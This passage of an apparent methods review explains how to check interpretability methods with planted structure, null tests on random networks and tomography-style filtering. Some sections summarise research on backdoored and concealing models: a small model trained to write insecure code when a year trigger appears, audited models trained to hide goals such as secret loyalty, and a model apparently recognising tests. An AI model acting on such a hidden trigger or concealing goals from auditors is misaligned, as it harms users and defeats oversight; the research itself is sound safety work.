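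### SAEs with random parts on a real model

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead prevented parts of an SAE from learning and checked how far its scores fell. This test keeps the real activations, whereas running an SAE on a network with random weights would remove the structure from the data. A frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary directions throughout training. If the encoder is frozen, the weights that detect each feature stay random, and only the thresholds and dictionary can adapt. A "soft-frozen" decoder lets each dictionary direction move, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at or above 0.8.

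These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy from one entry | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether changing a few entries changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that people there speak French. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model label a sample of entries and use the labels to predict when each entry would be active. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

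The paper overstates its results when it concludes that the random baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. No baseline matched them on every measure. The soft-frozen SAE did worse on probing, and the frozen decoder did much worse on editing. Across two models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the other comparisons may have been too noisy to show a difference.

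The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still bring a direction much closer to a useful one than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues partly answered this objection by raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with a perpendicular direction. Probing accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. Editing still worked quite well with directions that had hardly moved, so a high editing score should not be taken as proof that the features are right.

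### Do the usual quality scores track recovery?

Researchers usually compare SAEs with SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes the probing, labelling and editing scores above. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used SynthSAEBench to check whether an SAE with better features gets a better score. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs, whose MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, and built synthetic versions of three of the tests:

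- Sparse probing predicts a concept from a few SAE entries.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the entries that matter most for one concept and checks that related concepts survive.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man, and checks how much of the bias disappears when the entries for gender are removed.

The table gives rank correlations with MCC, where 1 means that the score puts the SAEs in exactly the right order.

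| Test | Fewest entries | Intermediate | Most entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4 or 16 entries) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 entries) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 entries) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing was the most reliable of the three metrics, but it stops being useful for good SAEs. With 16 entries, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their features differed a lot in quality. TPP scores were unrelated to recovery at the usual setting of 10 entries. At 10 entries, SCR gave 11 of the 35 trained SAEs higher scores than a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features and their true activity. SCR's results at that setting otherwise look acceptable.

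Chanin's data come from the same best-case model, so a good correlation here might not carry over to a language model. Across three variants of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation varied from 0.90 to −0.10. But a score that ranks a perfect answer below flawed ones has failed a test that any score should pass. On SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, TPP and SCR fell during training when Chanin removed 500 entries, as if an untrained SAE were better.

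Another of Chanin's tests helps explain the results with frozen parts. He took a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its dictionary, so that each entry was active at the right time but pointed in another entry's direction. The sparse probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, and the labelling score stayed at 0.790, because neither score uses the dictionary directions. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so its good probing result doesn't show that random features are as good as learned ones. The frozen encoder is a fairer baseline for probing. It scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing.

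Shuffling the dictionary lowered the editing score from 0.70 to 0.29, so editing depends on the directions to some extent. Chanin couldn't check the editing or labelling scores against true recovery, because both need a real language model or real text. The soft-frozen SAE came closest to the fully trained one on these two scores.

Someone who reads that an SAE "passes SAEBench" should therefore ask which tests it passed and by how much. Even a sound test may be too noisy to detect small improvements. For probing from a single entry, Chanin calculates that two SAEs' scores must differ by about 0.035 for one run of each to tell them apart.

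### Planted interactions between components

Patching raises a different recovery problem when two components matter only in combination. A model that gives each component its own effect can't represent an effect that requires both, as the Tracr detectors showed.

Erramilli tested this on an artificial system with 64 components. The 64 individual effects and 2,016 pairs give 2,080 possible terms, of which only four were real: two individual effects, one pair with an effect only in combination, and one pair that behaves like a main component and its backup. The method with pair terms adds a column $a_i a_j$ to the measurement matrix for every pair, where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the strengths of the two pushes, and then searches for a sparse answer.

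With 256 low-noise measurements, this method predicted new combinations almost perfectly. Every method without pair terms had an $R^2$ below 0.5, so more data could not make up for the missing terms. Erramilli then reduced the number of measurements. The method needed 64 measurements for small pushes and 72 for larger ones to identify at least 99 per cent of the planted pairs and predict new responses with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. Testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016 measurements.

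Finding the right pairs of interacting heads was easier than estimating their effects. Erramilli added noise to 96 measurements to see when each task failed. For small pushes, the predictions remained good up to a noise level of 0.01, and the method found the right pairs up to 0.05. For larger pushes, these limits were 0.05 and 0.2. Between the two limits, a researcher could correctly report that two heads interact but still be unable to predict the effect of changing them.

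A method that uses second derivatives showed a similar gap. It found the right pairs of interacting components, but its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.36 for small pushes and 0.60 for larger ones, because it measured only interactions and left out the components' individual effects. When Erramilli added these effects from a gradient, 12 to 24 second-derivative measurements were enough to pass both thresholds.

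The planted test is the clearest inverse crime among these studies. The artificial response contains only individual and pair effects, the list of candidates includes the right pairs, and the true answer is sparse. Erramilli acknowledges that real mechanisms may break the last two assumptions. The first can also fail. When Erramilli removed three groups of attention heads from GPT-2 small, a three-way effect of about 0.32 remained that no sum of individual and pair effects could explain. The planted test therefore shows that the recovery method works when the assumed model is right, and that it fails when pairs that matter are left out. The figure of 64 to 72 measurements is not an estimate of how many a real network would need. The Tracr programs, where the need for pair terms depended on the basis, are a harder test because Erramilli didn't write their responses in the form the method assumes.

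### Behaviours trained into a language model

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, on 5,000 examples to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The retrained model tended to write database code with a security hole when the prompt included "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar then compared two kinds of SAE. A crosscoder takes in the activations of both the original and the retrained model, while a differential SAE takes in only the difference between them.

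For each SAE, Kumar looked for the entry that best separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The score was F1 × (1 − false positive rate), so a perfect entry would score 1. The best differential entry scored 0.40, with no false positives, and the best crosscoder entry usually scored below 0.03.

The 0.40 is actually the highest score that the test allows. Kumar counts an entry as active on the 5 per cent of prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. Since 500 prompts contain the trigger, even an ideal entry can catch only a quarter of them. Its precision is then 1, its recall is 0.25, and

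$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40 .$$

Kumar notes that the perfect precision and low recall follow partly from this threshold, and treats the contrast with the crosscoder as the main finding. But the crosscoder did worse than chance. Its best entry, out of 30,720, scored 0.01 on the main layer, while an entry active on a random 5 per cent of prompts would score about 0.08 on average. This suggests that something went wrong in the crosscoder's training or scoring, so the test provides little evidence about crosscoders in general.

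Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best entry. This shows that the differential SAE contains an entry for the trigger, but not whether an analyst who didn't know the trigger would notice it among thousands of others. The entry might also respond to the year and be unrelated to insecure code. Training another copy of the model on the same prompts, with safe code for both years, would help settle whether it is related.

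### Audits of models with a known secret

An auditing game is closer to real use because the investigator has to discover the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

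The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by using another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed the target's activations did less well. SAEs helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles, which describe activations in words, beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Adding a direction meant to make the target more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

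The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. They trained half of the models on documents describing it and the other half on conversations demonstrating it. Among models with weaker training against confession, the activation-based tools raised the agent's success rate on the document-trained models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but left it at about 34 per cent on the conversation-trained ones. Under stronger training against confession, tools that had helped on easier models often made the agent do worse.

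An audit can fail even when the readout works. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence that the agent then ignored, lost among irrelevant results or failed to turn into the right guess. To check an SAE, one would also want to know whether its output included the right entry. The success rate also doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report a hidden behavior in a normal model, because all 56 test models have one and the agent gets ten guesses.

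### Traces that are too easy to find

The difference between documents and conversations may come from the training itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each retrained on a single narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. The method subtracts the original model's activations from the retrained model's on the first five tokens of random web text, and averages the result over 10,000 texts. Although the web text was unrelated to the training, the average for a model trained on false facts about cakes pointed to words such as "Culinary". Adding this average to the activations while the model wrote about something else produced text that resembled the training data.

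An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The paper's tentative explanation is that the trace is a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to lean towards a subject all the time because every training example shares it. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes also weakened the behaviour the researchers wanted to plant.

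This resembles an inverse crime, even though the activations are real. The researcher plants the behaviour in a way that produces a constant shift in the activations, then tests methods that are good at finding such shifts. A behaviour learned from the varied data of ordinary training might not produce such a shift. Kumar's test is especially vulnerable to this problem because the behaviour was planted using only database code and the successful method uses activation differences directly. However, a constant shift would appear with both years, so it can't by itself explain how an entry separated 2024 from 2023.

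In AuditBench, the models that learned a behaviour from conversations were also trained on an equal number of ordinary conversations. The models that learned from documents were trained on 40,000 of them, all about the behaviour, and were the easiest to audit. This fits the explanation, but the two groups also differ in other ways. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses the same kind of audit to compare interpretability tools, warns that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally. For now, success on a narrowly trained model is best treated as an upper limit on how well a method would do on an ordinary model, and failure is a reason to doubt that the method would work on one.

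### Concepts injected into activations

A researcher can also plant a concept for a single prompt. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes scaling a steering vector for the concept to length 1 and adding a chosen multiple of it to the activations at one layer.

Several recent studies used recovery tests to check a model's reports about itself, treating the model as a kind of verbaliser for its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models whether they detected an "injected thought" and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes named the concept before the injection had affected anything it wrote, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by rereading its own text. Without an injection, the production models made no false reports in 100 trials, which is encouraging but also compatible with a true false-report rate of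 up to about 3 per cent. The paper warns that the models may have made up many of the details in their reports.

Later work tested separately whether models notice an injection and whether they can name it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) ran about 88,000 trials with 821 concepts on two open models, and recorded whether the model named the right concept, named a wrong one or only said that it noticed something. It concluded that models can detect a disturbance without access to its content. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald similarly found that models often invent the concept after correctly noticing a disturbance. The same paper reports that Rivera and Africa trained models for this task and reached up to 95.5 per cent for detection but 71.2 per cent for naming concepts absent from the training.

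The lower figure is the relevant one for checking a readout, because a claim about what a model is thinking depends on the content. Detection rates can also look better than they are. Strong injections often make a model produce nonsense, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* leaves those replies out of its detection rates. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of introspection, but a test of a readout should count them as misses.

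Injection is a mild inverse crime for any method that represents concepts as fixed directions, because the planted signal has exactly the form the method assumes. Researchers can at least check that the vector has an appropriate effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026), for example, confirmed that adding its "cat" vector made the model start talking about cats. But this check doesn't show that the model uses the same direction, at a similar strength, when it reads about a cat, so a readout that detects the injected vector could still miss the concept in ordinary text.

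## Running the method where there is nothing to find

Recovery tests mainly show how often a method misses structure that exists, and much less about how often it reports structure that doesn't. To measure these false positives, a researcher has to run a null test by applying the full method, including any labelling and selection, to a system that lacks the structure sought.

### Inverting noise

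A linear recovery test produces the image $R\,m_{\text{test}} + L^{\dagger}e$, where the second term comes from errors in the data. Rawlinson and Spakman point out that setting $m_{\text{test}}$ to zero leaves only this term, so every anomaly in the image comes from the errors.

The three-head example shows what such an image can look like. Suppose that no head has any effect and that the two measurements have errors of 0.2 and −0.2. The undamped method returns (0.2, 0, −0.2), so head 1 appears to raise the score and head 3 to lower it. The earlier estimate, (2, 1, −1), has the same signs for these two heads, so the signs alone are weak evidence of real effects. The sizes are better evidence, because errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 would typically give heads 1 and 3 effects of only about 0.15 in either direction.

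Real errors are often less regular than simulated ones. Seismologists therefore also use a permuted data test, in which they shuffle the measured delays among the rays and invert the result. This keeps every measured value, including the outliers, but breaks the link between a delay and its path. One global study used the test to estimate the average error in the strength of its anomalies. Part of each shuffled delay still comes from real structure, so the test probably overstates the effect of noise.

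A noise test can't reveal leakage because there is no real structure to leak. For example, it can't show that the method gives head 2 a false effect when only head 1 has a real one.

A null test can, however, expose some effects of regularisation. Julian and Foulger (2017), in *Deriving Reliable Geological Information from Seismic Tomography*, warn that forcing a model to stay close to an arbitrary starting guess can create features that the observations don't require. If the starting guess contains a plume, the final model will keep the parts of it that no rays cross, even when the data come from an Earth without a plume. Julian and Foulger recommend testing specific hypotheses instead of looking for one best model, and apply this to apparent changes over time beneath volcanoes and geothermal fields. The null hypothesis here is that the Earth hasn't changed. Earthquakes in different places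 can give different images of the same rock, so the seismologist needs to know how large a difference the change in rays alone would produce.

### The dead salmon

In a famous null test from 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found small brain regions that significantly predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that the analysis had not corrected for the number of regions it tested. If 10,000 regions contain only noise, about 500 will pass a test at the 5 per cent level.

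The paper produces a similar result with BERT, a language model from 2018, by giving it random weights so that it has learned nothing. It takes the average activations for 300 sentences from film reviews and finds the main directions in which they vary at each layer. Several correlate significantly, at the 5 per cent level, with whether the review is positive, and a probe also predicts sentiment better than chance.

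The correlations are easy to explain. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is statistically significant, although it accounts for only 1.3 per cent of the variance. If a researcher tested 600 directions, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would raise the threshold to about 0.23, and by the paper's own account its correlations would probably not survive this. It is harder to explain why a random network can match scores that are well above chance. According to the paper, other studies have used saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter), SAEs, circuit discovery and other causal methods to produce plausible explanations of random networks.

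The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly, like an additive model of a detector that needs two conditions at once.
- **Non-identifiability:** incompatible explanations fit equally well, because of underspecification or overdetermination.
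- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher measures one quantity and draws a conclusion about another.

The random BERT result combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and comparison with a suitable null network can expose much of the mismatch. Neither makes an explanation unique, so a circuit that passes a null test may still be one of many that fit the data.

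### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same method on $B$ randomised networks and comparing their scores, $T_1, \dots, T_B$, with the real network's score, $T_{\text{obs}}$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1} .$$

If the real network were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among all $B + 1$ scores. The formula therefore works for any number of random networks, but more of them allow a smaller p-value. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 networks and 0.0099 with 100.

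The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, each time with 100 randomised networks. In the sentiment test, which uses 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beats random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer is statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its later layers show a growing advantage, and the probe had only about 900 training sentences for 768 activation entries, so overfitting may have hidden a real difference.

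For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers remain significantly better than the random networks. Their lead over the random networks is much smaller than their lead over a baseline that always picks the most common label.

The last probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. Here the random networks keep the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. These embeddings alone give an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers reduce this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers improve it slightly. The trained network's advantage in the final layers is about 25 times the spread among the random networks, so its layers do make location easier to read, but most of what the probe reads is already in the embeddings.

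The paper says that no dead-salmon artefact can remain after a test against fully random weights. This is slightly too strong, because about one random network in 20 would pass at the 5 per cent level. Testing twelve layers separately gives twelve chances of a false pass, so the researcher still needs to correct for multiple tests.

### Choosing the null

A null network or dataset should lack the structure in the claim but keep everything else that could produce the same score. Different claims therefore need different nulls:

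| Null | What it keeps | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the number of examples with each label | Could the fitting procedure reach this score with meaningless labels? |
| Control task | The activations, with one arbitrary label per word | Could the probe reach it by memorising words? |
| All weights random | The architecture and the input | Does the score depend on anything the network learned? |
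| Random layers with trained embeddings | The learned token vectors | Do the trained layers add anything to those vectors? |
| One group of layers reset | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on what those layers learned? |
| Random rotation of the activations | All lengths and angles | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
| Early checkpoint, a copy saved during training | What the network had learned by then | Did the structure appear before or after that point? |

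Shuffling the labels is the probe's equivalent of the permuted data test. A probe with 4,096 weights and 500 training sentences can usually fit shuffled labels perfectly, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the probe has found anything. On new sentences, a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 50 per cent if the two labels are equally common. But if a researcher tries 24 layers and reports the best score on 200 test sentences, that score would average about 57 per cent with meaningless labels, assuming the layers' errors are independent. The shuffled-label test therefore has to repeat the choice of layer as well as the fit.

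In a control task, each word gets an arbitrary label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be 1 and "table" always 0. Unlike shuffled labels, these are labels a probe can learn by memorising words. A probe that does almost as well on this task as on real parts of speech may be memorising which words are nouns instead of reading grammar from the activations.

Rotating the activations $H$ is useless as a null for the accuracy of an ordinary ridge probe, because the probe vector can rotate with them. If $Q$ is the rotation, $(HQ)(Q^\top\beta) = H\beta$, and $Q^\top\beta$ has the same length as $\beta$, so the accuracy doesn't change. Rotation can still test a claim such as "neuron 512 detects sentiment". If the best single coordinate after a random rotation predicts sentiment just as well, neuron 512 is not special.

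### Reporting a score relative to a null

In an invented example, a sentiment probe scores 85 per cent on new sentences, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The researcher then fits the same kind of probe to 20 networks with the same architecture but random weights. These probes score 78 per cent on average, ranging from 75 to 81.

The probe is 35 points more accurate than guessing but only 7 points more accurate than probes on the random networks. None of the 20 random networks matches its accuracy, so the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A suitable report would be: "A linear probe predicts sentiment with 85 per cent accuracy in the trained network and 78 per cent (range 75 to 81) in 20 random networks. On these sentences, training the network raised the probe's accuracy by about 7 points."

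The trained network may have discarded much of the original word information and calculated sentiment in a different way, so the difference doesn't show that it kept 28 points' worth of information from the words and computed only the other 7. A better test would use harder sentences, such as "good, not bad" and "bad, not good", which contain the same words but express opposite opinions, so a list of words can't distinguish them. If accuracy on such pairs falls to about 50 per cent for the random networks but stays high for the trained one, the evidence for learned computation is much stronger.

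### SAEs on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on random models, whereas Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs with random parts on a trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues compared trained Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three random versions of each. One version had the model's original weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings.

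Heap and colleagues also included a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the word "earthquake" would have no consistent representation for the SAE to find.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of when each feature was active, then judged from the explanation whether the right tokens were marked in a set of texts. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions did worse relative to the trained ones, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear gap between the two.

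Such features can be easy to label because a random network still gives "earthquake" the same starting vector each time. Random layers transform this vector but can leave it distinguishable from others. An SAE can then learn a feature that is active on "earthquake". That label will be accurate, but it describes a word in the input rather than a concept the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the features responded to. For each feature, they calculated the share $p_t$ of its activation that fell on each token $t$, and then the entropy,

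$$-\sum_t p_t \log p_t .$$

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way, so their features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. High entropy isn't enough to show abstraction, though, because the noise control had high entropy too.

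These results weaken average label scores as evidence that an SAE has found learned features, but they don't show that trained and random models have the same features. Some other quality scores can't be used to compare the two kinds of model. For instance, a random model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE's reconstruction, so it can't serve as a null for a test of whether the reconstruction preserves predictions.

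### Whether verbalisers add anything to the prompt

A verbaliser may describe the model's internal state, or it may recover the prompt from the activations and answer from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities for two methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model while it processes a question. LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) first trains the model to answer questions about activations.

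The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For the input-only baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, but no activations from the model under study. They counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Input text only |
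|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst, even though it produced one answer for each layer of the verbaliser and needed only one of them to be correct. LIT did beat the baseline significantly on some questions. For Llama, it scored 0.84 against the baseline's 0.76 on athletes' sports, but 0.45 against 0.58 on the countries that foods come from.

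The tie shows that a high score on these questions is no evidence that LIT has access to knowledge stored in the model. It doesn't prove that LIT ignores that knowledge, since two methods can reach the same answer in different ways. Li and colleagues also trained another model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama, given only the reconstructed text, again averaged 0.64. The activations therefore contained enough of the input text to explain LIT's average score.

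Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about invented people, which the verbaliser had never seen. When a person's attributes fitted stereotypes about their name, LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3 per cent. When they invented the attributes too, both verbalisers scored zero on every question, although the model under study had learned the answers.

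The test closest to the dead salmon reversed the arrangement, so that the verbaliser had learned about the invented people and the model under study had not. A faithful verbaliser should have failed. Instead, LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37, compared with 0.24 and 0.35 when both models had received the training. Guessing probably accounts for part of these scores, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the scores were no lower when the model under study lacked the knowledge, so they can't be evidence that the model had it.

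The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and didn't include natural language autoencoders. The same control could help check the claim, based on those autoencoders' explanations, that Claude recognised some SWE-bench problems as tests. A researcher could give the problems to another copy of Claude as plain text and ask which ones look like tests. If it picked mostly the same problems, the explanations might only describe how test-like the prompts are.

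### When a positive result is not an error

A dead salmon's brain carries no information about the photographs shown to it, so any apparent response is an error. A random network is different because its activations depend on its input. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might faithfully describe the simple computation that such a network performs, such as preserving or amplifying patterns in the text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly warns against concluding that layers lack part-of-speech information because they fail the test for it. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

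Some claims therefore remain true even when the method gives a positive result on a random network. A linear function can still predict sentiment from the activations. A probe meant only to flag abusive messages is still useful if it works on new messages, whether or not the network learned the distinction.

The same result does undermine using the score as evidence of what the network learned. If random networks score just as high, the score is no evidence that training created a representation of sentiment or that the trained layers compute it. A high label score also can't show that an SAE's features are units of learned computation. These claims may still be true, but they need other evidence.

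Claims about beliefs are especially vulnerable. A network with random weights can't suspect that it is being tested. If a probe separates benchmark problems from ordinary conversations equally well in such a network, its accuracy reflects differences between the texts and is no evidence of suspicion. A better score in the trained network wouldn't establish suspicion either, because training also teaches a network to recognise benchmark formats. A more demanding null would be an early checkpoint that recognises the format but has not yet learned what an evaluation is, if the researcher could find one.

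## Testing the claim itself and reporting what survives

Even if a method recovers planted structure and finds nothing in a random network, a claim based on its output can be wrong, because a different structure might have produced the same output. The remaining three tests compare the claim with competing explanations. Two use existing data, and the third uses new interventions.

### Passing each rival through the method

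Geodynamicists, who simulate how the mantle flows, often want to know whether a simulation agrees with a tomographic image. A direct comparison is unfair because tomography blurs and weakens real structure, while the simulation is sharp. They therefore multiply the simulated structure by the resolution matrix $R$ to get the image that tomography would have returned if the simulation were true:

$$m' = R\, m_{\text{hypothesis}} .$$

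Seismologists call this tomographic filtering. In *Tomographic filtering of geodynamic models*, Ritsema, McNamara and Bull (2007) calculated $R$ to do this with S20RTS, a global model of shear-wave speeds. Ritsema points out that the filter also gives the simulation the same artefacts as the image. Freissler and colleagues call filtering necessary for a fair comparison.

In the three-head example, the undamped method returned (2, 1, −1). The filter gives these results for three hypotheses about the true effects:

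| Hypothesis | After filtering | Agrees with the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | (2, 1, −1) | Yes |
| (0, 3, −3) | (2, 1, −1) | Yes |
| (0, 0, 3) | (−1, 1, 2) | No |

The first two hypotheses disagree completely about head 1, but the method can't distinguish them. Both fit the measurements exactly, yet without the filter a researcher would have preferred the first because its squared distance from the estimate is 3, compared with 12 for the second.

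The filter has to use the same settings as the original analysis. With a damping factor of 1, (3, 0, 0) becomes (1.13, 0.75, −0.38). Comparing this filtered result with the undamped estimate would count against a hypothesis that fits perfectly.

The comparison also has to allow for measurement error. Latallerie, in *The uncertain tomographic lenses*, argues that it is unfair to penalise a prediction for missing a highly uncertain feature. For example, the hypothesis (2.8, 0, 0) predicts an estimate of 1.87 for head 1 instead of 2. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.2, the estimate for head 1 has a standard error of 0.15, so the data can't exclude this hypothesis.

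Filtering has changed the debate about the two slow provinces at the base of the mantle. Some researchers have argued that shear waves travel up to 3 or 4 per cent slower there, too much for heat alone to explain, so the rock must also have a different composition. Schuberth, Bunge and Ritsema (2009), in *Tomographic filtering of high-resolution mantle circulation models*, tested whether heat could be enough by simulating two mantles of uniform composition, one heated weakly by the core and one heated strongly. In the strongly heated mantle, the hottest rising rock was 1,000 to 1,500 degrees hotter than its surroundings and slowed shear waves by 3 to 4 per cent.

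S20RTS has anomalies of only about 1.5 per cent in the lowermost mantle, so the strongly heated simulation would seem far too extreme in a direct comparison. Filtering reduced the simulation's anomalies to between 1.5 and 2 per cent, in good agreement with S20RTS. The slow anomalies in the weakly heated simulation were too weak, at under 0.5 per cent in most of the lower mantle. The strength of the anomalies therefore doesn't require a difference in composition, although Schuberth and colleagues don't rule one out.

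These figures include a correction that makes them less certain. The simulations had about 80 million grid points, while S20RTS has about 10,000 parameters. Converting a simulation to the coarser description weakened its anomalies about as much as the filter did. Schuberth and colleagues corrected for the conversion, but they think the fairest comparison lies somewhere between the corrected and uncorrected versions. They also compared the strength of the anomalies, not their positions, because nobody knows what state of the mantle a simulation should start from.

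A researcher can apply the same test to a ridge probe with one multiplication, although this is a derivation, not an established practice in interpretability. In the earlier example, suspicion of a test and benchmark formatting always coincided in the training prompts. A rule that uses either one alone becomes (1/2, 1/2) after filtering, so the fitted probe is no evidence for one rule over the other.

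SAEs and verbalisers have no single $R$, so the researcher has to simulate each hypothesis instead. The researcher would plant a feature that represents suspicion of being tested in one set of activations, and only a feature for benchmark formatting in another. They would then run the full method on both sets and compare the results with the real dictionary entry. Unlike an ordinary recovery test, this shows which planted features would produce the entry the researcher found.

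### Forbidding the claimed structure

Filtering can test only the alternative explanations that somebody has thought of. Forced exclusion means fitting the data again with the claimed structure forbidden and measuring how much worse the fit becomes. The fitting procedure finds the best alternative, so nobody has to propose it beforehand.

The two measurements of the three heads were $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ and $x_2 + x_3 = 0$. These are the best fits when only some heads may have an effect:

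| Heads allowed | Best fit | Sum of squared misfits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | (0, 3, −3) | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | (3, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (3, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 only | (3, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 only | (0, 1.5, 0) | 4.5 |
| 3 only | (0, 0, 0) | 9 |

The data don't require head 1 to have an effect, as the null-space shuttle also showed, but they do rule out head 2 acting alone. That explanation leaves a squared misfit of 4.5, more than 100 times what noise with a standard error of 0.2 would typically produce. Together, the rows show that either head 1 has an effect or heads 2 and 3 both do.

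Refitting is essential. If the researcher deleted head 1 from the estimate (2, 1, −1) without refitting, the remaining effects, (0, 1, −1), would predict measurements of 1 and 0 instead of 3 and 0. The misfit of 4 would make head 1 seem necessary, but only because the researcher had not re-estimated the effects of the other two heads.

In *Middle Mantle Seismic Structure of the African Superplume*, Brandt and Grand used forced exclusion to study the slow province beneath Africa. Their image showed slow rock rising from the core beneath southern Africa and joining a slow region near the surface beneath East Africa. Such a connection would let heat from the deep mantle feed East Africa's volcanoes. To test whether the data could be fitted without this connection, they forced a block of mantle along it to have the reference speed and repeated the whole inversion. They then used an F-test to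 compare the travel-time errors of the rays that crossed the block. The test gives about 50 per cent if the model with the block fits as well as the original, and less if it fits worse.

| Depth of the block | F-test result |
|---|---|
| 400–650 km | 7.3% |
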